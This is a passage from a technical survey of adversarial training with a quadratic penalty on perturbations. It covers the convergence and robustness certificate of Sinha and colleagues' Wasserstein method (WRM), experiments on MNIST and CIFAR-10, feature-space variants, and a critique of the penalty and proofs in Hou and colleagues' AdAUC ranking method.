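Lowering γ from 2ρ to 1.1ρ multiplies the limit on reach by 1.8 but κ² by 49. If ρ is known, a γ between 1.5ρ and 2ρ therefore looks like a reasonable starting point. The perturbation for an individual example can grow by a larger factor than the limit does. In the logistic example, lowering γ from 8 to 4.1 lengthened the perturbation fourfold.

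Part of this computation is due to the method rather than the problem. Lin and colleagues cite a lower bound for gradient-based algorithms that grows only like √κ/τ², and more complicated nested-loop methods match it up to logarithmic factors. At that rate, lowering γ from 2ρ to 1.1ρ multiplies the computation by about 2.6 instead of 49. A modified single-loop method achieves κ/τ². But even the lower bound grows without limit as γ approaches ρ, so no gradient-based method can keep the computation small for the smallest margins on every problem in this class.

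The theoretical step sizes are also conservative. The step for δ is 256 times as large as the step for θ at κ = 3, and 7,744 times at κ = 21. In experiments on robust regression and generative models, Lin and colleagues tried ratios of only 10, 100 and 1,000. They also cite a local analysis in which a ratio of order κ, rather than κ², is necessary and sufficient for convergence near a solution.

Taking a single ascent step per update reduces computation, but it requires storing a perturbation for every example until that example comes up again. Boţ and Böhm compared this with taking about 15 ascent steps per update, which gave slightly better accuracy on adversarial examples but took about eight times as much computing time.

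### When the penalty can shrink to zero

If the loss is concave in δ, then ρ = 0, and any positive γ makes the inner problem strongly concave. The penalty is then only a computational aid, and γ can shrink as the required accuracy increases.

Kong and Monteiro, in *An Accelerated Inexact Proximal Point Method for Solving Nonconvex-Concave Min-Max Problems*, write the penalty as ‖y − y₀‖²/(2ξ), where y is the inner variable and y₀ is a fixed point in the allowed set, so γ = 1/ξ. They show that the penalised maximum falls short of the true one by at most γD²/2, where D is the diameter of the allowed set. For a ball of radius ε, D = 2ε, so this bound is four times the bound γε²/2 that holds when y₀ is the clean input at the ball's centre.

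To reach a tolerance τ, Kong and Monteiro set γ = τ/D. The penalty's gradient then has norm at most γD = τ at the perturbation that maximises the penalised loss, so this perturbation is also nearly stationary for the unpenalised loss. As γ shrinks, the surrogate's smoothness constant in θ grows like 1/γ, but the number of steps an accelerated method needs grows only with the square root of this constant. The total number of steps therefore grows like 1/τ² times 1/√τ, or 1/τ^2.5. Each step requires an exact solution of a penalised inner problem, which Kong and Monteiro assume is available.

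They also consider the stricter goal of finding a θ close to a nearly stationary point of the true worst-case loss. This requires γ of order τ² and computation of order 1/τ³. The corresponding bound for Lin and colleagues' simpler method, which has no penalty, is of order 1/τ⁶.

A concave loss doesn't strictly need a penalty on δ. *A Single-Loop Smoothed Gradient Descent-Ascent Algorithm for Nonconvex-Concave Min-Max Problems* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) instead adds the quadratic (p/2)‖θ − z‖² to the outer problem, where z is a running average of past parameters. This term damps the oscillations caused by alternating descent and ascent steps. Because z follows θ, the term vanishes once training settles, so it introduces no lasting error even though p stays fixed. For general concave inner problems, the method needs on the order of 1/τ⁴ iterations to make the gradients in both variables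 small.

For a weakly concave loss with ρ > 0, the guarantee is lost if γ falls below ρ, and more computation does not remove the error caused by the penalty. In the earlier example 2aδ + b + δ² with a = 0, the penalised adversary leaves the input unchanged for every γ > 2, so it falls short of the true maximum by 1 however close γ is to 2.

### The error under a size limit

With a Euclidean size limit ε in place, the bound γε²/2 on the gap between the true maximum m and the penalised maximum φ̄ has a lower counterpart that training can compute:

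(γ/2)‖δ*‖² ≤ m − φ̄ ≤ γε²/2

The lower bound holds because the unpenalised loss at δ* is φ̄ + (γ/2)‖δ*‖², and m is at least as large. For the same reason, the loss on which the model trains, f(δ*), is closer to the worst case than φ̄ is:

m − f(δ*) ≤ (γ/2)(ε² − ‖δ*‖²)

In the logistic example with a logit margin of 2 and ε = 0.5, the worst allowed perturbation just reaches the decision boundary. At γ = 4.1, the loss at δ* is 0.391 and the true maximum is 0.693, a shortfall of 0.302. The bound on this shortfall is 0.308, so it is nearly exact here.

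For images, the bound can be too large to be useful. The usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 per pixel allows a Euclidean length of up to 1.74, which makes the bound about 1.5γ. If ρ were 1, for example, the bound would be at least about 1.5 for every γ in the concave regime. Cross-entropy rises by that much when the probability assigned to the correct class falls from 1 to 0.22.

To reduce the bound to 0.1, ρ would have to be below about 0.07 at the same limit of 8/255 per pixel, or the limit would have to shrink to about 2/255 with ρ = 1. In real networks, ρ may be much larger. Srinivas and colleagues measured an average Hessian norm of 501 after adversarial training on CIFAR-100. If ρ were 501, the bound at 8/255 would be about 760.

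Since γ cannot go below ρ, reducing this bound for a given ε requires a model with lower curvature. For a linear logistic classifier, the reach limit G/ρ equals 4/‖w‖, so halving w doubles the limit but makes predictions less confident. In deeper networks, a training penalty on curvature, such as Singla and Feizi's, can lower the curvature.

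## Training with a Wasserstein penalty

Sinha and colleagues derived the penalised adversary from distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model to do well on every distribution close to that of the data. Their method, WRM, perturbs each training example by δ*, the maximiser of the penalised loss, and then updates the parameters on the perturbed examples. In this framework, the shared budget described earlier limits how far the whole data distribution may move.

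### The distance between two distributions

Think of a dataset of n examples as n piles of probability mass, each of size 1/n. A transport plan specifies how much mass moves from each old position z₀ to each new position z. If moving one unit of mass costs c(z, z₀), the Wasserstein distance between the old distribution P₀ and the new distribution P is the cost of the cheapest plan:

W(P, P₀) = min over transport plans of the average of c(z, z₀)

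For example, if the cost is ½(z − z₀)² and two equal piles at 0 and 10 must move to 1 and 11, the lowest-cost plan shifts each pile by 1 and costs 0.5. Sending the pile at 0 to 11 and the pile at 10 to 1 produces the same new distribution at a cost of 50.5.

For classification, the cost is half the squared Euclidean distance between the inputs, and infinite if the labels differ, so the adversary cannot change labels. A Wasserstein radius r then allows a root-mean-square perturbation length of up to √(2r). The experiments of Sinha and colleagues use the full squared distance, so their γ corresponds to 2γ here.

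Other measures of distance, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, only let the adversary change the weights of existing examples. A Wasserstein ball also contains distributions over new inputs, including perturbed images. The robust training problem is

min over θ of max over P with W(P, P₀) ≤ r of E_P[ℓ(θ; z)]

where E_P is the average under P.

### From distributions back to single examples

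Searching over all distributions near P₀ looks harder than searching for one perturbation. Replacing the limit r by a penalty splits the search into one problem per example:

max over P of { E_P[ℓ(θ; z)] − γW(P, P₀) } = E_P₀[φ_γ(θ; z₀)]

W is a minimum over transport plans, so subtracting γW makes the left-hand side a maximum over plans of the average of ℓ(θ; z) − γc(z, z₀). A plan can move each example independently of the others, so the best plan moves each z₀ to the z that maximises this penalised loss, where the loss equals φ_γ.

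With the limit r in place, a second duality holds:

max over P with W(P, P₀) ≤ r of E_P[ℓ(θ; z)] = min over γ ≥ 0 of { γr + E_P₀[φ_γ(θ; z₀)] }

The left side cannot exceed the right, by the same argument as for a single perturbation. Equality holds even though the loss need not be concave in the input, because the average loss is linear in P and W is convex in P, which makes the adversary's problem concave in the distribution. Sinha and colleagues take the result from Blanchet and Murthy and give a shorter proof for continuous, convex cost functions.

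A limit on each perturbation separately does not have this property. An example is the linear logistic classifier with ‖w‖ = 4 on many copies of an input with logit margin 3, which lies 0.75 from the decision boundary. If every copy may move by at most 0.5, none crosses the boundary and the worst loss is 0.31. If the limit of 0.5 applies only to the root-mean-square length of the perturbations (r = 0.125), the adversary can move 12% of the copies by 1.39, well past the boundary, and the rest by 0.11, which gives an average loss of 0.39.

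The two equally high peaks that appeared earlier at γ = 8/3 are at these two distances. Since 8/3 is below ρ = 4, the attack is outside the concave regime. When γ > ρ, each input has a single maximiser, so the adversary never splits its mass.

*Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) constructs attacks that can split an input's mass among several points. The method collects candidate points for each input, then optimises how much mass to send to each under the shared budget. Standard attacks, such as the AutoAttack suite, put all of an input's mass on one perturbed version.

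### What an average budget guarantees for one input

If no input moves by more than ε, the Wasserstein distance is at most ε²/2. So an upper bound on the distributional worst case at r = ε²/2 is also an upper bound on the usual adversarial loss, averaged over the inputs.

The two adversaries can still differ greatly in strength. For small ε, a per-input limit raises the average loss by about ε times the mean length of the input gradient. A shared budget raises it by ε times the root-mean-square length, which follows from minimising over γ the sum of γr and the average φ_γ, with φ_γ ≈ ℓ + ‖g‖²/(2γ). Suppose one example in a hundred has a gradient of length 10 and the rest have zero gradient. The average loss then rises by 0.1ε under the per-input limit and by ε under the shared budget, because the shared-budget adversary moves only the one vulnerable example, by 10ε.

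*Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (2023) uses this kind of sensitivity analysis to design attacks under both types of budget and derive bounds on adversarial accuracy.

A bound on the average worst-case loss only weakly limits the loss on any particular input. If the average over n inputs is at most B, the loss on one of them could be as high as nB. The bound also limits how many inputs an attack can make the model misclassify. A misclassified input has a cross-entropy loss of at least log 2, about 0.69, so the fraction of inputs misclassified is at most B/log 2. For B = 0.1 this is about 14%, but the bound does not show which inputs are at risk.

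A guarantee for one input requires that input's own surrogate value, φ_γ. If φ_γ + γε²/2 is below log 2, no perturbation of length up to ε can change a correct prediction. For the earlier logistic input at distance 0.5 from the boundary, this condition certifies a radius of 0.37 at γ = 8 and 0.497 at γ = 4.1. WRM training lowers the average of φ_γ but may leave it high for some inputs.

### Algorithm and convergence

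Each update of WRM has three steps:

1. Draw a training example (x₀, y) at random.
2. Starting from δ = 0, run gradient ascent on ℓ(θ; x₀ + δ, y) − (γ/2)‖δ‖² until the value is within τ of the maximum. Call the result δ̂.
3. Update the parameters by θ ← θ − α∇θ ℓ(θ; x₀ + δ̂, y), projecting θ back if the parameters have to stay within some set.

In their experiments, Sinha and colleagues took 15 ascent steps per update. Their simple implementation took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other forms of adversarial training.

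Their Theorem 2 shows that the algorithm approaches a stationary point even when the loss is nonconvex in θ. Let F(θ) be the expected value of φ_γ, Δ the height of its starting value above its minimum, and σ² a bound on the variance of the gradient from a single example. Write L_φ = L_θθ + L_θz L_zθ/(γ − L) for the smoothness constant of the surrogate in θ, from the earlier lemma. With the constant learning rate α = √(2Δ/(L_φσ²T)), T updates give

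average over t of E‖∇F(θₜ)‖² ≤ σ√(8L_φΔ/T) + 2L_θz² τ/(γ − L)

The first term shrinks like 1/√T, the usual rate for stochastic gradient descent on a smooth nonconvex function. The second term comes from stopping the inner search early, and it is the square of the earlier bound on the error in the parameter gradient. It does not depend on T, so longer training cannot remove it.

Both terms grow as γ approaches L. If every smoothness constant equals 1, lowering γ from 2 to 1.1 raises L_φ from 2 to 11 and the second term from 2τ to 20τ. Keeping the first term unchanged then takes 5.5 times as many updates, and keeping the second unchanged requires dividing τ by ten. Because the inner search converges linearly, reducing τ tenfold takes only a fixed number of extra ascent steps for a given γ, about 6 at γ = 2 and 48 at γ = 1.1.

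The theorem requires γ > L at every θ reached during training, and it guarantees a small gradient rather than a small loss. If the loss is convex in θ, the algorithm approaches the minimum of F, again at the rate 1/√T.

### The robustness certificate

A trained model comes with an upper bound on its worst-case loss. Theorem 3 of Sinha and colleagues states that, with high probability over the n training examples, every θ, r and γ satisfy

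max over P with W(P, P₀) ≤ r of E_P[ℓ(θ; z)] ≤ γr + average φ_γ + eₙ

where P₀ is now the true data distribution and eₙ allows for the finite sample. For fixed γ, the part without eₙ is a straight line in r. It touches the worst-case loss for the training set at the radius r̂ = average of ½‖δᵢ*‖², which is the budget that the penalised adversary uses. At every other radius the line lies on or above the worst-case loss, so the certificate is still valid there but may be loose.

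The sampling error eₙ grows like √(d/n), where d is the number of parameters. For a network with a million parameters and the 60,000 training images of MNIST, √(d/n) is about 4 before multiplying by the constants, which exceeds the loss of a uniform guess, 2.3. Sinha and colleagues concede that the bound may be too large for security-critical use. Applying the duality directly to a test set avoids eₙ, but the guarantee then covers only attacks on that test set.

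Theorem 4 shows that if γ > L, the value of the budget r̂ on the training set is close to its value on the true distribution, with an error that again shrinks like √(d/n).

### Experiments in the nearly concave regime

For a first test, Sinha and colleagues drew points in the plane from a standard normal distribution and labelled them by whether they lay within √2 of the origin. They removed points near this circle to leave a wide gap between the classes, and about 70% of the remaining points were in the inner class. They trained small networks with hidden layers of 4 and 2 units and either ELU or ReLU activations. They set γ to 2, which is 4 if the penalty is written with a factor of one half. For the ELU network, this made the inner problem strongly concave over the training data.

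Since most points belong to the inner class, a robust boundary should lie towards the outside of the gap and be roughly circular. WRM moved the boundary further out than ordinary training or one-step adversarial training did. With ELU units the boundary was symmetric about the origin, but with ReLU units it was visibly uneven. This fits the theory, which gives no guarantee for ReLU networks, but one small example cannot show that ReLU's lack of smoothness caused the unevenness.

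"Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training" compares WRM on MNIST with ordinary training, one-step and iterated fast-gradient training, and PGD training, using a network with three convolutional layers and ELU activations. It sets γ to 0.04C₂, where C₂ = 9.21 is the average Euclidean length of a training image. This gives γ = 0.37 in the paper's notation, or 0.74 if the penalty is written with a factor of one half. To match the budgets, it sets ε for the other methods to the root-mean-square length of WRM's perturbations. All the iterative methods use 15 inner steps.

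Every method classified at least 99% of clean test images correctly. Under PGD attacks in both the Euclidean and ℓ∞ norms, all the adversarially trained networks had lower error than the ordinary one, and WRM had the lowest. The certificate, plotted without eₙ, was almost tight near r̂.

The average squared distance that a penalised adversary moved the test images varied by orders of magnitude between training methods and was smallest for WRM. For a fixed γ, shorter perturbations mean smaller loss gradients at the perturbed images. Small gradients can make a model more stable, but they can also cause gradient-based attacks to miss adversarial examples, and all the attacks in these experiments were gradient-based.

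In another comparison, Sinha and colleagues lowered the attack's penalty until each network misclassified a given digit. WRM's errors looked more reasonable to a human because the perturbed image resembled another digit.

At this value of γ, the inner problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training images. The convergence theorem requires concavity for all of them throughout training, not only for the finished network, so its assumptions held only approximately even in the main experiment.

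The penalty also kept the adversary far weaker than the strongest attacks on MNIST. The ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 that Mądry and colleagues used allows a perturbation of Euclidean length 8.4 if every pixel changes by the full amount. At γ = 0.74 the penalty on this perturbation is 26, so it would increase the penalised objective only if it raised the loss by more than 26.

A reinforcement learning experiment applied the same idea to cart-pole, a simulated task in which a controller balances a pole on a moving cart for up to 400 steps. With a heavier pole, the robust controller lasted 334 steps on average and the ordinary one 150. The averages were 400 and 245 with a shorter pole, and 398.5 and 190 with stronger gravity.

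### Experiments with a weaker penalty

Halving γ to 0.02C₂ gave the training adversary a larger budget, but the inner problem was no longer strongly concave for over 10% of the training images. The differences between WRM and the other methods became less apparent.

In a separate test, Sinha and colleagues fixed the attack's penalty and varied the γ used in training. When the attack had a larger budget than the training adversary, performance fell gradually. Lowering the training γ improved robustness, but each further reduction helped less. They attribute the shrinking gains to the difficulty of solving the inner problem, which they can no longer do efficiently at small γ.

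They also compared WRM with methods trained under an ℓ∞ limit, set to the average largest pixel change in WRM's perturbations. WRM matched the other methods when the training budget was small. With a large budget, it did better on clean images and under imperceptible attacks in both norms, but worse under large attacks, especially in the ℓ∞ norm.

The budget matching may explain part of this pattern. A Euclidean adversary concentrates its changes on a few influential pixels, so its largest pixel change is relatively big. The ℓ∞ methods could then change every pixel by that amount, so they trained against a stronger attack overall. Such training would probably reduce accuracy on clean images and help against large attacks. A heuristic version of WRM with a squared ℓ∞ penalty showed similar trends.

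### The objection about small perturbations

The main criticism of WRM is that its guarantees cover only small perturbations. One of the paper's reviewers for ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, similarly said that the robust problem is about as easy as the ordinary one if the loss is smooth and one does not ask for too much robustness. Packt's *Certifiable Distributional Robustness with Applying Principled Adversarial Training*, a short summary of the paper and its reviews, reports an average score of 9, along with the complaint that some key claims seemed inaccurate and that comparisons with proper baselines were missing.

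Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that WRM becomes a heuristic like the other methods for large adversarial budgets, and that how to train certifiably secure models efficiently in that regime remains an open question. They also doubt that large ℓ∞ attacks are the right test, since such attacks can make an image unrecognisable to people. They think an adversary that concentrates its changes on critical regions of the image would be more relevant.

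This reply answers the objection only for applications where small perturbations are the main threat. Large ℓ∞ attacks may be a poor test, but changing the norm does not make the loss less curved.

Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* that a penalty strong enough for concavity pulls the perturbed examples back to the training data, so that robust training becomes almost the same as ordinary training. In their experience, values of γ that give a useful adversary are far below L. They add that computing even a network's largest slope exactly is NP-hard, and that the available upper bounds are loose, reaching the order of a million for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The same difficulties generally arise for the curvature, and they are often worse.

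### WRM's inner search on CIFAR-10

In October 2020, Christina Kouridi published a PyTorch implementation of Sinha and colleagues' main algorithm. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues ran an independent test on CIFAR-10. Their baseline, particle ascent, is WRM's inner search with a penalty too weak to make the problem concave. The table gives test accuracy (%) on clean images and under attacks of Euclidean size 0.5, along with training time in seconds.

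| Training method | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.12 | 14.76 | 0.20 | – |
| PGD training | 90.05 | 53.37 | 50.26 | 659 |
| Particle ascent | 90.08 | 52.41 | 48.86 | 1,320 |
| Particle ascent with reassignment | 91.39 | 55.31 | 54.47 | 3,612 |
| Convex-network map | 91.41 | 58.11 | 57.71 | 4,037 |

Particle ascent was slightly less robust than PGD training and took twice as long. In this test, then, WRM's inner search had no advantage over PGD once the penalty was too weak to make the inner problem concave. Particle ascent also reduced accuracy on images with common corruptions such as noise and blur, from 81.9% for ordinary training to 79.2%, so robustness to small shifts in pixel values did not carry over to these corruptions.

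The last two rows are new methods that keep the quadratic penalty but improve the search. They rely on the fact that, in the best attack on a whole dataset, exchanging the destinations of examples cannot reduce the total squared distance. An exchange leaves the set of perturbed examples, and hence the average loss, unchanged, so if it lowered the penalty, the original attack could not have been optimal.

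Separate searches can violate this property when the penalised loss has several peaks. In a two-dimensional example from Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues, gradient ascent moves (−1, 1) to (2.17, 1.98) and (1, −1) to (−3.96, −2.00), for a total squared distance of 36.6. Swapping the two end points lowers this total to 28.0 without changing the average loss.

Their first method, multi-start particle ascent, alternates gradient ascent with reassignment. After each round of ascent, every example takes whichever perturbed point in the batch gives it the highest penalised loss, even if another example found that point. This lets an example leave a poor local maximum. They prove that, for any γ, the result approaches the global maximum as the batch grows, provided the data distribution has positive density everywhere. For images with thousands of pixel values, random starting points cover the space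 very thinly, so the batch sizes feasible in training may be far from this limit.

The paper's second method trains a single map for all the examples, given by the gradient of a neural network that is convex in its input. Every such map has the no-exchange property. The method was the most robust in the table, but it took three times as long to train as particle ascent.

Wasted distance probably explains at most part of these gains. For particle ascent, reassigning end points one-to-one would have reduced the average squared distance by about 0.0008. The attacks in the table allow a squared length of 0.25, so if both figures use the same pixel scale, the waste is about 0.3% of that. Being able to move to a higher peak that another example has found may matter more.

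Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also bound the effect of inner-search errors on training when the loss is convex in θ. The robust loss at the average of the parameters over H updates exceeds the minimum by at most the average shortfall of the inner search plus a term of order 1/√H. The shortfall is not multiplied by 1/(γ − L), and the bound does not require concavity in δ. But below the threshold, the size of the shortfall cannot be determined during training.

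### Measuring distance in feature space

Other work changes the space in which the adversary pays for distance. Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, wanted models that cope with new conditions, such as a different season or different weather, after training on data from a single source. Such changes can alter nearly every pixel while leaving the content of the image the same. They therefore penalise the distance between features, meaning the outputs of the network's last hidden layer:

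maximise over x of ℓ(θ; x, y) − (γ/2)‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖²

where h(x) is the feature vector. The factor of one half is already present, so γ needs no conversion.

WRM discards each perturbed example after one update. Volpi and colleagues instead alternate between training the model for a while and generating a batch of perturbed images, which they add permanently to the dataset. Later rounds can start from images that earlier rounds produced, so the data may move further from the source than one penalised search would allow.

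The best perturbed features have a simple approximate form when γ is large. If g and H are the gradient and Hessian of the loss with respect to the features at h(x₀), then

h(x) ≈ h(x₀) + (γI − H)⁻¹ g

where I is the identity matrix. This is the exact maximiser when the loss is quadratic and γ exceeds the top eigenvalue of H.

For a softmax classifier, g = Σⱼ pⱼwⱼ − w_y, where wⱼ is the final-layer weight vector of class j, pⱼ its predicted probability and y the correct class. As in pixel space, the surrogate is approximately the clean loss plus ‖g‖²/(2γ) when γ is large. (Volpi and colleagues print the coefficient as 1/γ, but their cost function, half the squared distance, gives 1/(2γ).) This penalty pulls the probability-weighted average of the class weights towards the weights of the correct class, whereas weight decay pulls all weights towards zero. The penalty is close to zero for examples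 that the model classifies correctly with high confidence.

Concavity is harder to guarantee in this setting because the search is over pixels and h is a nonlinear network, although the loss may satisfy γ > ρ as a function of the features. Even a linear h may be constant along some directions in pixel space. Neither the loss nor the penalty changes along those directions, so many images can share the same best features. Volpi and colleagues assume in their theorems that every feature vector corresponds to some image, and they describe their iterative procedure as a heuristic.

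Since the size of a future shift is unknown, they train several models with different values of γ and, for each test image, use the most confident one. They report better performance on unseen domains in digit recognition and in labelling street scenes pixel by pixel. *Learning to Learn Single Domain Generalization* (2020) continues this approach by creating several artificial domains and measuring their distance from the source in an embedding space.

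### Other transport costs and larger models

Ordinary adversarial training also fits the Wasserstein framework if the transport cost is zero up to distance ε and infinite beyond it. For every γ > 0, φ_γ is then the usual worst-case loss within ε. According to *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026), this cost is the most popular choice, but its jump from zero to infinity makes statistical results hard to prove, and the adversarial risk is not continuous in general. The quadratic cost avoids the jump, but it does not limit how far each individual input can move.

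*A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training* (Bui, Le and colleagues, 2022) brings PGD training and TRADES into one distributional framework. TRADES is a widely used method that adds a penalty to the clean loss for differences between the predictions for clean and perturbed inputs. Bui and colleagues start by observing that both methods perturb each example independently, whereas a distributional adversary can consider the examples together.

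*Promoting Ensemble Diversity with Interactive Bayesian Distributional Robustness for Fine-tuning Foundation Models* (2025) uses the penalised relaxation of Sinha and colleagues as part of the theory behind a method for fine-tuning much larger pretrained networks. The method aims to make the members of an ensemble differ from one another, so its success would not show that the quadratic penalty protects these networks against adversarial inputs.

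## Adversarial training for ranking on imbalanced data

AdAUC, Hou and colleagues' method for training a model to rank examples rather than classify them, uses the quadratic penalty for a different purpose. The penalty is meant to justify exchanging a minimum and a maximum, so that an algorithm can attack each training example separately.

If 1% of patients have a disease, a model that labels everyone healthy is 99% accurate but detects no cases. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids this problem by measuring how well the model ranks examples. It is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. If two positives score 0.8 and 0.4 and three negatives score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, five of the six pairs are in the right order and the AUC is 0.83. Random scores give an AUC of about 0.5, however rare the positives are.

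Since AUC counts pairs, training uses a loss on pairs. Let h(x), between 0 and 1, be the model's score, and let n₊ and n₋ be the numbers of positives and negatives. Hou and colleagues use the average square loss

(1/(n₊n₋)) Σᵢ Σⱼ (1 − h(xᵢ⁺) + h(xⱼ⁻))²

Every positive is paired with every negative, so the best perturbation of one example seems to depend on the perturbations of every example in the other class. With 1,000 positives and 9,000 negatives, one update of the perturbations would involve nine million pairs.

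### From pairs to single examples

Earlier work by Ying and colleagues gets rid of the pairs. Let m₊ and m₋ be the mean scores of the two classes, v₊ and v₋ their variances, and d = m₋ − m₊. Expanding the square gives

average pair loss = v₊ + v₋ + (1 + d)²

The variance v₊ is the minimum over a of the average of (h − a)² over the positives, and v₋ is the same for the negatives with a scalar b. The square d² is the maximum over α of 2αd − α². With these substitutions, every term becomes an average over single examples. If p is the fraction of positives, one example contributes

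- g = (1 − p)(h − a)² − 2(1 + α)(1 − p)h − p(1 − p)α² if it is positive;
- g = p(h − b)² + 2(1 + α)ph − p(1 − p)α² if it is negative.

Minimising the average of g over a and b and maximising it over α gives p(1 − p) times the pair loss minus one. These constants do not affect training, and Hou and colleagues leave them out. With perturbations added, the training problem is

min over θ of max over δ of min over a, b of max over α of (1/n) Σᵢ g(θ, a, b, α; xᵢ + δᵢ)

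Hou and colleagues consider this chain of four operations hardly tractable. If the minimum over a and b could move in front of the maximum over δ, the two maxima would be adjacent and their order could be swapped. For fixed α, the maximisation over δ could then be done separately for each example.

### Exchanging the minimum and the maximum

Sion's theorem allows the exchange if the objective is convex in a and b and concave in the perturbations. The average of g is convex in a and b but generally not concave in the perturbations. Let r be the average of g after maximising over α. Hou and colleagues assume that r is weakly concave in all the perturbations jointly, with constant γ\*, and subtract a multiple of ‖x₀ + δ‖² from each example's g. The formulas here use the penalty (γ/2)‖x₀ + δ‖², so γ is twice their coefficient.

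Their Proposition 2 states that a coefficient above γ\* makes the exchange valid and each example's inner problem strongly concave. It applies only to the penalised objective, so it does not show that the original, unpenalised problem equals its exchanged version.

The condition on the coefficient is also wrong as stated. Each example's penalty enters the average with weight 1/n, so it lowers the curvature of r by only γ/n. The exchange therefore requires γ > nγ\*, a threshold of nγ\*/2 in the notation of Hou and colleagues. Their condition guarantees this only for datasets of one or two examples.

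The required penalty need not grow with the dataset, because r is an average and γ\* is typically of order 1/n. Suppose the score has slope at most G and Hessian eigenvalues between −K and K. Differentiating r twice then gives nγ\* ≤ 4G² + 6K for every n. For a linear model whose score is the sigmoid of w·x, this bound is about 0.83‖w‖².

Concavity of r does not imply that the objective is concave for each fixed α, although the proposition claims both. A counterexample has one positive with score h = 0.1eᵟ, where δ lies between −0.5 and 0.5, one negative whose score is always 0, and a = b = 0. Then r is proportional to h² − h, which is concave in δ as long as h is below 1/4, so γ\* = 0. But at α = −1 the objective is proportional to h² − 1, which is convex in δ. A tiny penalty satisfies the proposition's condition but leaves this inner problem convex. A γ above 4G² + 6K is enough for both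 claims, since the same bound holds for every α between −1 and 1.

### A penalty centred at zero

Expanding the penalty of Hou and colleagues gives

(γ/2)‖x₀ + δ‖² = (γ/2)‖x₀‖² + γ⟨x₀, δ⟩ + (γ/2)‖δ‖²

The first term is constant and the last is the usual penalty. The middle term rewards perturbations that cancel the image. Where the loss is flat, an adversary with the usual penalty leaves the input unchanged, but an adversary with this penalty moves every pixel towards zero. Zero is black if pixels are scaled from 0 to 1, or a uniform grey or similar colour if the average pixel value has been subtracted from the inputs.

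This pull can easily outweigh the loss. For a CIFAR-10 image with an average pixel value of 0.5 and the limit of 8/255 that Hou and colleagues use, brightening every pixel by the full amount adds about 96γ more to the penalty than darkening every pixel does. At the optimal α, an attack can raise g by at most 3(1 − p) for a positive example and 3p for a negative one. For a linear model with ‖w‖ = 1, setting γ to the bound of 0.83 makes the difference in penalty about 80, so the largest possible increase in g is less than 4% of that difference. The adversary therefore mostly darkens the image, whether or not that affects the ranking.

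The penalty also affects the two classes unequally. With p = 0.1, the largest possible gain is 2.7 for a positive and 0.3 for a negative, so the same γ restrains attacks on negatives nine times as strongly.

None of this is necessary for the exchange, because the same proof works with the usual penalty, (γ/2)‖δ‖².

### The attack separates without a penalty

The penalty is unnecessary when scores lie between 0 and 1. The quantity 1 − h(x⁺) + h(x⁻) is then never negative, so its square never decreases when the positive's score falls or the negative's score rises. Perturbing each positive to lower its score as much as possible, and each negative to raise its score as much as possible, therefore maximises the loss of every pair at once. With the loss and score range that Hou and colleagues use, maximising the sum over pairs is the same as maximising each pair separately, although they state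 that the two generally differ.

The exchange also holds without a penalty. Set a and b to the class averages of these worst-case scores, and suppose the adversary chooses other perturbations, which raise the average positive score by D and lower the average negative score by F. The squared distances to the fixed a and b then contribute an extra D² + F². But in each pair, 1 − h(x⁺) + h(x⁻) falls by some amount s and stays non-negative, so its square falls by at least s². Averaged over the pairs, the square falls by at least (D + F)², which is no smaller than D² + F². The adversary therefore gains nothing by deviating, even if it knows a and b.

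Maximising or minimising a single score is still a non-concave problem for a neural network. A penalty could make this problem easier, as it does in WRM, but ranking examples in pairs is not a reason to add one.

The same argument applies to ordinary attacks on a two-class model. The cross-entropy loss of a positive example is −log h(x), which also rises as the score falls, so an exact attack on cross-entropy finds the same worst perturbations as an exact attack on the pair loss. PGD with sign steps follows the same path for both, because the two gradients differ only by a positive factor, which taking the sign removes. An attack on g, however, can fail if α lags behind its optimal value during training. If h exceeds 1 + a + α for a positive example, the gradient of g points towards a higher score, so the attack helps the model.

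Yang, Xu and colleagues (2023) reach a similar conclusion in *Revisiting AUC-Oriented Adversarial Training with Loss-Agnostic Perturbations*. They show that, under mild conditions, training with perturbations based on the score or on an ordinary per-example loss solves an equivalent problem. They also object that AdAUC implicitly assumes the attacker knows the model was trained with an AUC loss. The attacker does not need to know this if the worst perturbation is the same for all these losses.

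This weakens Hou and colleagues' motivation for a special attack. In their illustration, an attack aimed at accuracy lowers accuracy from 0.8 to 0.6 but raises AUC from 0.714 to 0.762. AUC cannot rise if every positive's score falls and every negative's score rises, so some scores must have moved in the model's favour, which could happen only if the attack's search was incomplete.

### The algorithm as printed

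For each batch, AdAUC takes up to 10 PGD steps on the images, then one ascent step on α and one descent step on θ, a and b. A target for the first-order stationary condition starts high and falls linearly to zero, so the model trains on weak perturbations early and on stronger ones later.

The attack step in the printed algorithm increases an ordinary loss ℓ(h(x), y) with no penalty. The appendix gives the pixel limit, the step size of 2/255 and the learning rates, but no value of γ. Two other lines look like misprints. The clipping step centres the allowed range on the perturbed image instead of the clean one, so it restricts nothing. The stopping rule makes the attack keep perturbing examples that have already met the target and stop perturbing those that have not.

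Public code for adversarial AUC training shows no penalty either. XCurve's documentation page *loss AdversarialAUROC* describes a loss whose arguments are the class ratio, a, b and α. A second version adds two regularisation coefficients, and its optimiser has a gamma argument that scales the gradient updates, not a penalty. The training example in XCurve's *optimizer AdvAUCOptimizer* runs PGD on the AUC loss with the same pixel limit, step size and step count as Hou and colleagues, and passes no penalty strength to the attack. The attack function could still contain a fixed penalty, but the algorithm, settings and documentation all suggest that practical AdAUC training does not use one.

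### The convergence theorem

Hou and colleagues prove a bound on the average squared gradient of the worst-case objective during training. The bound requires κ = L/μ ≤ 7/6, where L is the largest of several smoothness constants and μ is the strong-concavity constant. The proof uses the same μ for concavity in the perturbations and in α.

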